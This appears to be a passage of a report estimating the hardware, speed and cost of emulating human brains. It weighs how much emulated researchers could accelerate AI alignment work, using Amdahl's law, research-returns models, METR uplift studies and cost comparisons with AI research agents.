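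Carlsmith's figure is not far from the 2–5 × 10¹⁵ for the simple design with event-driven synapses. Fifteen H100s can do 10¹⁵ operations a second for about $30 an hour. An emulation that needed only this much would be 1,300 times cheaper than the memo's central estimate and 2,700 times cheaper than its pessimistic one, and 1% of the world's AI hardware could run more than 25,000 copies.

However, Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the computer has enough memory. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes in total, which is less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, so a scanned person's wiring would not fit. Storing even one byte per synapse would take about 2,100 H100s and cost over $4,000 an hour, and one byte is not enough to record which neuron a synapse connects to.

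The estimate also assumes the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. It is best read as a guess at the computing power a well-designed AI would need to match human abilities. To run a particular person with so little computing power, someone would have to turn the full emulation into a much smaller program that still behaves like that person.

### Distillation

Distillation is one way to try this. Developers would run the full emulation, record its inputs and responses, and train a smaller neural network to give the same responses. The network could replace the whole emulated brain or only parts of it. AI companies already use distillation to make cheaper versions of their large models.

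A network smaller than the brain's might be able to reproduce a researcher's reasoning. The brain is probably not the most efficient way to do what it does, because it evolved under tight limits on energy and materials and had to use whatever learning methods its chemistry allowed. Much of its activity also has little to do with abstract thought, and a smaller network might leave that out without affecting the reasoning.

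Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) have already done something similar for single neurons. They trained small networks, available as *FCI neuron TCNs*, to predict the spikes and voltage of each of 24 detailed neuron models from its inputs. They then used the networks' errors to measure each neuron's complexity, counting neurons that were harder to imitate as more complex. They found that the shape of the dendrites and the nonlinear behaviour of the synapses make human cortical neurons more complex.

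Replacing each neuron with its own network wouldn't reduce the computation an emulation needs, though. Each of these networks has three layers of 128 units, and passing signals between the layers takes at least 33,000 multiplications per time step. At one step per millisecond, that is 33 million a second, about ten times as many operations as the five-compartment neuron needs. A network would reduce the computation only if it replaced a large group of neurons.

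The savings also depend on which group of neurons is replaced. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, so replacing it would greatly reduce the arithmetic. But if most of the synapses are in the neocortex, replacing the cerebellum would save much less memory. Most of the potential memory savings would then be in the neocortex, where mistakes would be most likely to damage a researcher's judgement.

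The compute needed to train the smaller network depends on what it can learn from. If developers can divide the brain into regions and train on each region's spikes, one second of emulation provides tens of billions of spikes. Training would take far longer if they could use only what the emulated person says and does, because a second of that provides a few words at most.

Short-term behaviour is probably the easier part to distil. The memo's guess is that distilling a person's next few seconds of responses would cost little compared with creating the emulation, but it expresses much less confidence about distilling how their thoughts, memories and beliefs change over months. A network trained only on short stretches of behaviour has no examples of a slow change of mind, such as a researcher gradually losing faith in an approach. To provide them, developers would have to run the full emulation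 for months at a time. At $40,000 an hour, one emulated month would cost about $29 million, and a hundred would cost $2.9 billion. Developers with enough hardware could run many months in parallel, but that would not make any single month finish sooner.

The emulated person would also have to live through all of those months to produce training data, which raises an obvious moral problem.

Even a successful distillation might remove the reason for emulating someone. A network trained only to match a person's behaviour is a simulation, so it may not respond as the person would in new situations. Developers could reduce this risk by training the network to match the brain's internal activity as well. But the more of that activity it has to reproduce, the less computation distillation is likely to save.

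## How fast an emulation could run

Estimates of how fast an emulated person could think range from about five times human speed to more than a million times. Measured speeds are much lower. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), simulating one second of activity in a network with as many neurons as a human brain took at least 65 seconds.

### Where "a million times" comes from

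The million-fold figure comes from comparing how fast signals travel in electronics and in nerve cells. The economist Robin Hanson makes this comparison in *Scales*, a chapter of his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulated person). Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal travel time were the only limit, and the computer were the size of a brain, an emulation could run faster than a brain by the same factor.

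Hanson also compares reaction times. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. A program that could simulate one neuron firing in 10,000 of these cycles would be about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron. Hanson concludes that speedups of at least a million times seem feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

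Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to a limit he calls the "top cheap" speed. The brain's neurons work in parallel, so an operator can divide the work of simulating them among more processors. Twice as many processors finish an emulated hour in half the time, so the hour costs the same. The typical emulation in his book runs about a thousand times faster than a person.

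Nick Bostrom makes similar comparisons in *Superintelligence* (2014). A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a two-gigahertz processor completes ten million cycles between spikes at that rate. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster, and his simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. He writes that it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon at 10,000× human speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at 1,000,000×. These examples illustrate what such speeds would mean but don't show that a computer could reach them.

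### The five-times ceiling

The 2026 memo that estimates one emulation would need about 20,000 chips gives a much lower speed, because it bases the speed on what those chips would have to do. All the chips have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time before they start the next. If the emulation runs at s times real-time speed, each step can take at most 100/s microseconds of real time.

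The arithmetic for the neurons alone uses up much of that:

neurons per chip: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ / 20,000 = 4.3 million

operations per step: 4.3 million × 345 ≈ 1.5 billion

time at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second: about 11 microseconds

At 5×, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for handling synapses and exchanging spikes. At 10×, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the chips to finish the arithmetic. The memo concludes that an emulation could run at up to about 5×.

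Hanson's million-fold speedup and the memo's 5× are compatible because they describe very different machines. An H100's cycle lasts about half a nanosecond, some 330 times longer than the switching time Hanson used, which reduces his speedup from 1.3 million to about 4,000. Hanson's calculation also gives every neuron its own processor, whereas each of the H100's 16,896 arithmetic units would simulate about 250 neurons, which reduces the speedup to 16. Simulating 20 milliseconds of the memo's neuron model takes about 34,500 cycles, rather than the 10,000 in Hanson's calculation, which reduces it to 4.6. Buying more chips would reduce the number of neurons per unit but wouldn't make the circuits switch faster.

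### Testing the ceiling

The memo's figure of 11 microseconds depends on half-precision arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as full precision on these chips. At full precision, updating the neurons takes 22 microseconds per step, which is too slow for even a 5× speedup. Half precision could also erase small changes in voltage, as it could with synapse strength, because near −50 millivolts the values it can represent are about 0.03 millivolts apart.

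Fetching synapse data from memory is a bigger problem. If neurons fire once a second on average, each of the 20,000 chips has to move about 31 megabytes per step, even after the moderate pruning that this chip count assumes. That takes about 10 microseconds at an H100's top speed of 3 terabytes a second, but 35 to 104 microseconds at the 10–30% of top speed that the memo expects for scattered data. At those lower speeds, the emulation would run at roughly 1× to 3× real time. If neurons fired three times a second, it would run slower than real time.

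This fits the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that memory capacity and the links between chips, not raw processing power, are the main hardware bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size. It also means simpler neuron models wouldn't help much, because their spikes would still have to reach as many synapses.

None of this makes 5× a physical limit, because using more chips would leave each one with fewer neurons and synapses to simulate. An unpruned emulation needs about 44,000 H100s just to hold its data, and with that many the arithmetic takes 5 microseconds per step, which is short enough for 10×. The table extends the calculation to higher speeds, assuming no pruning, one spike per neuron per second and work divided perfectly evenly among the chips.

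| Speed multiple | Clock time per 0.1 ms step | H100s for the neuron arithmetic | H100s to fetch the synapse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 2,300 | 12,000–36,000 |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 11,000 | 60,000–180,000 |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | 23,000 | 120,000–360,000 |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | 230,000 | 1.2–3.6 million |
| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds | 2.3 million | 12–36 million |

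Running one person at 100× would therefore take roughly 3–9% of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026. The chips alone would draw about 0.8 to 2.5 gigawatts. Newer chips read memory faster, so fewer would be needed.

Hanson's argument about cost holds up well here. At real-time speed, the 44,000 chips cost about $88,000 per emulated hour, and many of them are there only to hold data. At 100× speed, the chips would spend more of their time working, so an emulated hour would cost less, about $24,000 to $73,000. Each hour of real time would then cost about $2.4 million to $7.3 million, because it would contain 100 emulated hours.

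These figures depend on the work dividing perfectly, which it doesn't quite do in practice. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Using four times as many machines made the run about 3.8 times faster. For a network half that size, the last doubling of machines made the run only about 1.5 times faster, because each machine had so little left to calculate that it spent more of its time waiting for messages.

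### Where network delay stops the gains

If the chips had to exchange spikes after every step, running at 100× would leave them one microsecond for each exchange. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network, so the emulation could not run faster than about 93×, however many chips it had.

But spikes in a brain also take time to arrive. If a spike takes a millisecond to reach its target and the simulation runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the receiving chip doesn't need the spike for another ten steps. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes simulators that therefore exchange spikes only once per shortest signal delay in the network. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) used a model of the fly brain in which every signal takes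 1.8 milliseconds to arrive. This delay allowed the software in one of their simulations to calculate in steps of 0.1 milliseconds but exchange spikes only once a millisecond.

In Feng and colleagues' network, spikes between processes take 75.7 steps on average to arrive, but the fastest take only one. Their program sends the urgent spikes first, then uses spare capacity to send others early, while the processors are still calculating. This made the simulation run 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software.

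In mammals, a signal takes roughly half a millisecond to cross a chemical synapse, even between neighbouring cells. At 100×, the chips would have five microseconds for each exchange, enough for a few hops. A single hop would take up all the available time at about 470×, and three hops would do so at about 155×. Three is realistic because the network layout that worked best for Feng and colleagues can need that many. Gap junctions have almost no delay, so cells that share one would have to be on the same chip.

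Today's networks therefore limit an emulation to somewhere in the low hundreds of times human speed, which is far above 5× but below the speed of Hanson's typical em. His figure of a million also assumes a computer as small as a brain. A data centre 150 metres across is about 1,000 times as wide as a brain, so the advantage of electronic signals over the fastest nerve fibres falls from about a million to about a thousand. Running an emulation at more than a few hundred times human speed would take more hardware, packed much more densely.

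### Speeds that researchers have measured

The fastest run with a real connectome is of a worm. In *Syn2Logic*, Podobas (2026) put all 302 of the worm's neurons on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange for a particular task, and ran them about 5,600 times faster than real time. The chip runs 56 million cycles a second, which works out to 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time per cycle. This is close to the machine Hanson imagined, and it shows that an emulation can run thousands of times faster than real time when the whole nervous system fits on one chip.

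An emulation of a human brain wouldn't fit on a single chip. Podobas estimates that a custom chip emulating a worm's nervous system would need 0.28 square millimetres of silicon. At that density, 86 billion neurons would need about 80 square metres, roughly the silicon in 100,000 H100s. Human neurons also have about 100 times as many synapses each, so the area needed would be far larger.

Fly models run much closer to real time. Wang and colleagues ran Shiu and colleagues' brain model on 12 of Intel's brain-like Loihi 2 chips. When they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, only 0.3% of the neurons were active, and each simulated second took 0.054 seconds, about 19 times faster than real time. When they made every neuron fire 5 times a second, the model ran at about real time, and at 40 times a second it took 5.8 seconds per simulated second. On an ordinary processor, the same model takes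 4.4 to 14 seconds per simulated second.

Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, fitted a simulation of the male fly's brain and nerve cord onto a single FPGA. It ran at about 1.15 times real time on average, simulating 100 milliseconds of fly time in 87 milliseconds, though constant bright input slowed it to just below real time. To fit the neurons' states into the chip's memory, Ye stored some of them less precisely. Overall activity hardly changed, but only about 42% of spikes exactly matched those in the uncompressed version. It isn't clear whether an emulated person could tolerate these differences.

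The best record of progress in simulation speed comes from a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Its connections follow average statistics rather than a map of any particular brain. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that one simulated second took several minutes in 2014, when the model came out. By 2023, a single graphics card could run it at 3.7 times real time, and a cluster of 35 FPGAs reached 20 times real time, or 50 milliseconds per simulated second. Current software for ordinary processors takes longer than that just to pass messages between machines.

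Larger networks are much slower. In the human-scale run by Lu and colleagues, a simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times a second and 119 seconds at 30. The memo's figure of 1/120 of real time is the slowest of the three. But cutting the firing rate to about a quarter reduced the time by less than half, so at one spike a second the network would probably still run about 50 times slower than real time.

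| System | Neurons | Hardware | Speed multiple | Real connectome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podobas's worm, 2026 | 302 | 1 FPGA | about 5,600× | yes |
| Wang and colleagues' fly brain, 2025 | about 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.17× to 19× | yes |
| Ye's fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 1 FPGA | about 1.15× | yes |
| Patch of cortex, 2023 | about 77,000 | 35 FPGAs | 20× | no, average statistics |
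| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, 2025 | 9 million | 145,728 machines | – | no |
| Lu and colleagues' human-scale network | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics processors | 1/119 to 1/65 | no, estimated from MRI |
| Feng and colleagues' human-scale network, 2026 | 86 billion | 18,432 machines | – | no, estimated from MRI |

Feng and colleagues report how efficiently their network ran, but they don't give a speed multiple for it or for the mouse simulation they summarize.

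To reach 5× speed, the memo's processors would have to finish each step in 20 microseconds. Lu and colleagues' processors took at least 65 milliseconds, over 3,000 times longer, with simpler neurons and less than a third as many synapses. Hardware explains part of the difference, since each of their processors had only a fifth of an H100's memory. Their network also had no signal delays, so it couldn't use the extra time that delays provide. Nobody has yet shown that better chips and software can make up the rest of the difference.

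Longer steps would make an emulation faster but less accurate. Wang and colleagues' sugar test ran at 81× instead of 19× with steps of one millisecond. Lu and colleagues already used steps of that length. Their neurons' voltages were off by about 5% after one simulated second, compared with a run using very short steps, and the error tends to grow in longer runs. That might not matter in a study of average brain activity, but it could in an emulation that has to reason for days.

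An emulation that learns would probably run even slower, because none of these speeds accounts for long-term plasticity, and some of them depend on leaving it out. Wang and colleagues fitted the fly brain onto 12 chips by letting connections of equal strength share storage, which works only while the strengths stay fixed. Feng and colleagues can regenerate synapses instead of storing them, so there is no stored strength for experience to change.

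## From faster thinking to faster alignment research

An emulated researcher who thinks five times faster won't finish a project five times sooner, because experiments take as long as before. Adding copies also helps less than one might expect, because researchers in the same field often duplicate each other's work.

### The speed-up of a single project

Let p be the share of a project's time that the researcher spends thinking, which here includes reading and writing, and let s be the speed multiple. The thinking shrinks to p/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the project speeds up by a factor of

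1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

For example, a ten-month project might consist of eight months of thinking and two months of waiting for experiments, so p = 0.8. At 5× speed, the thinking takes 1.6 months and the whole project takes 3.6, which is 2.8 times faster. At 1,000× speed, the thinking takes about six hours, but the experiments still take two months, so the project is only five times faster.

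The table shows the result for four kinds of alignment work. The shares of thinking are assumptions, not measurements.

| Kind of work | Share of thinking | Speed-up at 5× | At 100× | At 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | 95% | 4.2× | 17× | 20× |
| Theory with some experiments | 80% | 2.8× | 4.8× | 5.0× |
| Experiments on trained models | 50% | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| Studies with human volunteers | 20% | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |

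Faster thinking helps theory the most, because someone trying to prove that a training method can't produce a certain kind of behaviour needs little besides time to think and a computer to check the proof. In interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, the gain depends on the model's size. An experiment on a small network may take seconds, while one on a leading model needs a cluster of chips. Research on oversight often involves testing whether ordinary people can catch an AI system's mistakes, and those people would still work at normal speed.

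A fast researcher could fill the waiting time with other projects. Each project would still take as long, but more would finish every year. The extra projects would need extra computing for their experiments, so this works only while chips are available.

### Adding copies

Economists often model a field's rate of progress as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. Charles Jones included a term like this in a 1995 model of economic growth to account for duplicated research. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast.

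In 1993, Samuel Kortum cited estimates of the power ranging from 0.1 to 0.6, based on how the number of patents rises with research spending. Patents are a rough measure of progress, and alignment research produces few of them, so the 0.5 used below is an assumption. It lies towards the upper end of that range.

If emulations do as much work as E extra researchers, the research multiple is

((N + E) / N)^λ

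Suppose the field has 1,000 human researchers. About 20 emulations would fit on 1% of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026. If each ran at five times human speed, which is optimistic on that many chips, they would supply as many hours as 100 researchers, or 10% more than the field has now. The research multiple would be 1.1^0.5, or about 1.05, so the field would gain about 18 days of progress a year.

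In the other case, each emulation needs only 15 H100s. The same hardware could then run about 27,000 of them at normal speed, and the research multiple would be 28^0.5, or about 5.3. But a scanned person's wiring doesn't fit on 15 chips, so this case would need a very successful distillation.

Across Kortum's range of λ, the first case varies only from 1.01 to 1.06, while the second varies from 1.4 to 7.4.

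The size of the field also matters. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cited a 2022 estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. The field has probably grown since then, and AI systems now add labour too, so the next table gives several sizes, with λ at 0.5.

| Researchers without emulations | With 20 emulations at 5× | With 27,000 at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (the 2022 estimate) | 1.15 | 9.5 |
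| 1,000 | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| 3,000 | 1.02 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.005 | 1.9 |

The row for 10,000 may be the most realistic, even if there are far fewer human researchers. AI that can do alignment research also counts towards the total, and there may be a lot of it by the time anyone can emulate a person.

These figures count one emulation at 5× as five ordinary researchers, which overstates its contribution in one way and understates it in another. It is an overstatement because the emulation still has to wait for experiments. If 80% of its work is thinking, it does the work of 2.8 researchers instead of five, and the research multiple in the first case falls from 1.05 to 1.03.

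It is too strict because a fast researcher doesn't have to divide the work. If everyone in a field ran at 5× and had enough computing power, progress would be five times faster, whereas five times as many people would make it only 2.2 times faster. If the 20 fast emulations worked on their own and never duplicated anyone else's discoveries, their rate of progress would be 5 × √20, or about 22, compared with √1,000, or about 32, for the humans. Adding the two rates and dividing by the humans' rate gives a research multiple of 1.7.

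The figure of 1.7 is too high to be realistic. By the same arithmetic, splitting the 1,000 humans into two groups of 500 would speed up the field by 41%, and no reorganisation is likely to do that. So the true figure for the first case is probably above 1.03 and well below 1.7, if the emulations are about as good as the average researcher.

Copies of a single person are likely to duplicate more work than different people would. If twenty people each had an independent 10% chance of thinking of the idea that solves a problem, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them would think of it. Twenty copies of one of those people that all thought alike would have only a 10% chance between them. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because their experiences would differ once they started running. Their operators could also reduce duplication by giving them different problems or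 by scanning several people with different backgrounds.

### Work that outlasts a copy

The calculations so far assume that an emulation can do any task a human researcher can. Its faithful duration limits this.

| Faithful duration (emulated time) | Clock time at 5× | Examples of work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | checking one step of a proof |
| 1 day | 4.8 hours | criticising a research plan |
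| 1 month | 6 days | a small theoretical project |
| 1 year | 73 days | a line of research that builds on its own results |

A copy that has to restart every day could leave notes for the next one. If each copy spends two hours of an eight-hour day reading notes, the operators lose a quarter of its labour. This slows research surprisingly little when there are many copies. With 27,000 emulations, the research multiple falls from 5.3 to 4.6, because the field already has more labour than it can use efficiently.

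Tasks that the copies can't do at all matter much more. Suppose half of the field's work takes longer than a copy can stay faithful, and has to alternate with the other half. The formula for a single project, with 0.5 as the share that speeds up and 5.3 as the speed, then gives a research multiple of only 1.7. If copies can do just a fifth of the work, the multiple is 1.2. Keeping copies faithful for longer would therefore help more than adding thousands of copies.

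### Published figures for the gain from emulation

Nobody has emulated a person, so every figure for emulated alignment research is an estimate. Published estimates are either calculated from stated assumptions or simply asserted. Most are about the speed of a mind rather than the progress of research.

| Source | Figure | What it describes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10,000× and 1,000,000× | speed of one mind | assertion, as an illustration |
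| Hanson, 2016 | about 1,000× | speed of a typical emulation | model of hardware and costs |
| *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* | no number | researchers who "simply" run faster | assertion |
| Comments on the same dialogue | 100 years of research | what a field could achieve, at no stated speed | assertion |
| Rough estimate for 20,000 chips, 2026 | up to 5× | speed of one emulation | model |
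| First case above | 1.05 | research multiple | model |
| Second case above | 5.3 | research multiple | model |

Even if hardware could reach the speeds in the first two rows, research would speed up by much less. If 80% of the time on an alignment project is spent thinking, even a researcher running at 1,000,000× would finish it only about five times faster.

### What AI help has done for researchers

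The closest measured evidence comes from people who work with AI tools, which could also speed up research and have proved hard to evaluate.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran trials with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI in early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a second trial that began in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. These are speed-ups of about 1.2× and 1.04×, and the confidence intervals for both include no effect.

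METR considers the later data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. So the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed. The same problem could affect a trial of emulations if researchers withheld their best problems from the group they expected to be slower.

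Other measurements show that saving time on tasks is different from getting more done. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The analyst thought the staff's real productivity gain was substantially lower. People use AI most on tasks that suit it, and some of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand.

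METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The survey gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand might have taken many more hours, but the dashboard may not be worth those hours. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working three times faster but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so these figures may not be typical.

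Emulated researchers would probably show a similar gap, because someone with five times as many hours would do the most valuable work first and spend much of the extra time on less valuable work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of choice by giving everyone the same task, making a model-training script run faster. Participants had eight hours and were randomly assigned one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. The pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

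The closest thing to a measured research multiple comes from a whole company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's benchmark results, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. If that means 80% of the additional progress, AI help alone would give a multiple of about 1.8.

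The range is wide, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

This evidence is hard to convert into an estimate of how much emulation would speed up alignment research. An AI tool takes over some of a person's tasks and brings knowledge the person may not have, whereas an emulation does all of its own thinking, faster, with only the knowledge of the person scanned. It could therefore help with work that AI tools handle badly, but it would have no special advantage in the coding tasks where AI saves the most time. Most of the evidence also comes from programming and model development, where success is easier to measure than in alignment.

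METR found that progress roughly doubled at Anthropic, which had advanced AI systems, a large staff and a great deal of computing. This makes the first case's multiple of 1.05 easy to believe. A multiple of 5 would be more than twice what METR found.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The calculations for added copies assume that every researcher has enough computing power for experiments. People have debated since 2025 whether progress depends on this, because the answer also determines how far AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips. Extra researchers will soon have to wait for hardware if each advance requires a certain number of large experiments, but they can keep making progress if good judgement lets them get the same result from fewer.

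*TastyBench* quotes a warning from the AI 2027 forecast that research would reach "sharply diminishing returns" from hardware limits and delays unless AI became better at choosing experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing at four AI companies to study whether researchers could replace computing. They largely could in one version of the analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the leading models.

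METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the more optimistic view. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But the AI industry's stock of chips was growing quickly during this period, so the assessment doesn't show what would happen if compute stayed fixed while the number of researchers rose.

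*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured more directly how much computation good judgement can save. Its eight research tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. A human expert or an AI model decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coding agent ran them in every case. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours and last up to 120 hours in total. The researchers recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

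The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, the model would typically need about 17. This measures how well someone uses experiments, which are the part of a project that faster thinking alone doesn't shorten.

One of their side experiments comes closer to the case of a fast emulation, which would have much more time to think between experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made another model, Opus 5.0, keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the experiment had finished. The model searched the literature more widely, often predicted results, and decided beforehand what would make it stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is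 also consistent with no improvement.

If an emulated researcher gained as much from extra thought, it would need 1.38 times less experimental time. For the project with 80% thinking, the formula becomes

1 / (0.2/1.38 + 0.8/s)

The speed-up rises from 2.8× to 3.3× at a speed multiple of 5, and from 5× to 6.9× at 1,000. Experiments would still limit the project, though less severely. An efficiency gain as large as Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts would raise the speed-up at 1,000 to 11×.

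Alignment research probably offers less room for such gains than these tasks do. In each task, participants received a score showing how well an attempt had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had seen their scores. But many alignment problems have no reliable score, so an emulated researcher would often have to work without one.

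The tasks also didn't require anyone to choose a problem or invent something new. Jaffe and Sherburn had one AI classify 540 solutions from other AI models. None of these solutions, and none of the human experts', contained a component that was new to the literature. The benchmark therefore measures how well people and models combine and adjust known methods, and doing that may not be enough to solve alignment.

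Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into an existing forecasting model, and its estimated probability that better research judgement alone could keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency on a single chip improves at the same rate as efficiency in large projects.

Computing is a more immediate problem for emulations because they need the same chips as the experiments. Running an emulation on 20,000 H100s for an hour uses as much hardware time as 500 complete attempts at a TasteVal task. An emulated researcher would have to choose experiments extremely well to make up for the ones displaced by running it.

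### Whether a century of research would be enough

Speeding up research, even by a large multiple, would help only if more research leads to a solution. Commenters on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* disagreed about this. One thought that faster researchers would not be enough, but that uploading could also make it possible to upgrade them. Another replied that a community of ordinary researchers could probably solve alignment in a hundred years, if it is solvable at all, and that they could also use the time to work out how to upgrade themselves.

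The answer was a guess that such a community would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution", and that everyone would die when someone used it. On this view, the field can't recognise a wrong answer, and more time doesn't change that.

Others asked what the guess assumed. The outcome might depend on who does the research, such as only the most careful tenth of the field or many copies of one person. It also depends on what happens at the end of the hundred years. Failing to find a solution by then needn't be fatal if researchers can say so and AI developers are willing to wait, but it is fatal if someone builds a very powerful AI on schedule using whichever idea looks best.

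Another commenter doubted that the outcome would depend on the quality of the research. Faster researchers might find nothing useful, or developers might ignore what they find. In this commenter's view, not building such an AI is already a strategy that would certainly work, but not everyone will adopt it.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, provides some evidence on how well safety researchers agree about which work is promising. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of proposals for experiments. To build a test for AI models, the team kept 92 pairs on which researchers had confident preferences after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Even on these pairs, Anthropic estimates that researchers agree only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

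This disagreement supports the pessimists to some extent, because a field without shared standards may struggle to reject a bad idea. But researchers who disagree this much are also unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer. They were also judging plans, and finished work is easier to judge because it comes with results.

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, so theorists don't have to rely on each other's opinion of it. But finding out whether the proof's assumptions hold for a real AI system takes experiments, and the most informative ones may need AI systems that are too dangerous to test freely.

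A century of emulated research would also contain far fewer experiments than a real century. At 5×, emulated researchers would need 20 years of clock time to live through a century. At 100×, they would need only one year, but would see just one year's worth of large training runs and of the accidents and surprises that normally reveal which ideas were wrong. Running 100 researchers at that speed would take about three to nine times the world's total AI hardware at the end of 2026.

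If the pessimists are right that the main difficulty is recognising wrong answers, emulations would be most useful as critics. Finding a flaw in someone else's argument takes less time than developing a new theory, so even a copy that stays faithful only briefly could do it. But copies of the same critic would tend to miss the same flaws, so emulations of ten different people would be more useful than a thousand copies of one.

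## Whether emulated researchers would come in time and be worth using

By the time anyone can emulate a critic or a theorist, AI systems will probably have been doing the same jobs for years. They already do some alignment research, and they are thousands of times cheaper.

### What an hour of research costs

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the cost of running an emulation with the cost of hiring the person it copies. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour. An emulation on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour and does one to five hours of work in that time. Each hour of work therefore costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the person. The lower figure assumes the emulation runs at five times real time, which would be hard to reach on that many chips. Without pruning, a real-time emulation would cost about $88,000 an hour,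 440 times as much as the person.

The memo estimates the cost of AI work from the price of generating text. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a leading model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would take several hours and cost over $100,000, roughly a million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the work in research comes before the write-up. Two experiments from 2026, in which AI agents ran research projects from start to finish, give more accurate costs.

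Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the first, in which nine copies of Claude studied how a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the stronger one's full potential. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The nine copies cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing for their experiments.

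In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems, such as deception and flattery, to fix in small models. They estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

| Researcher | Cost per hour of work | Number that 1% of the world's AI hardware could run | Available |
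|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $150–200 | – | now |
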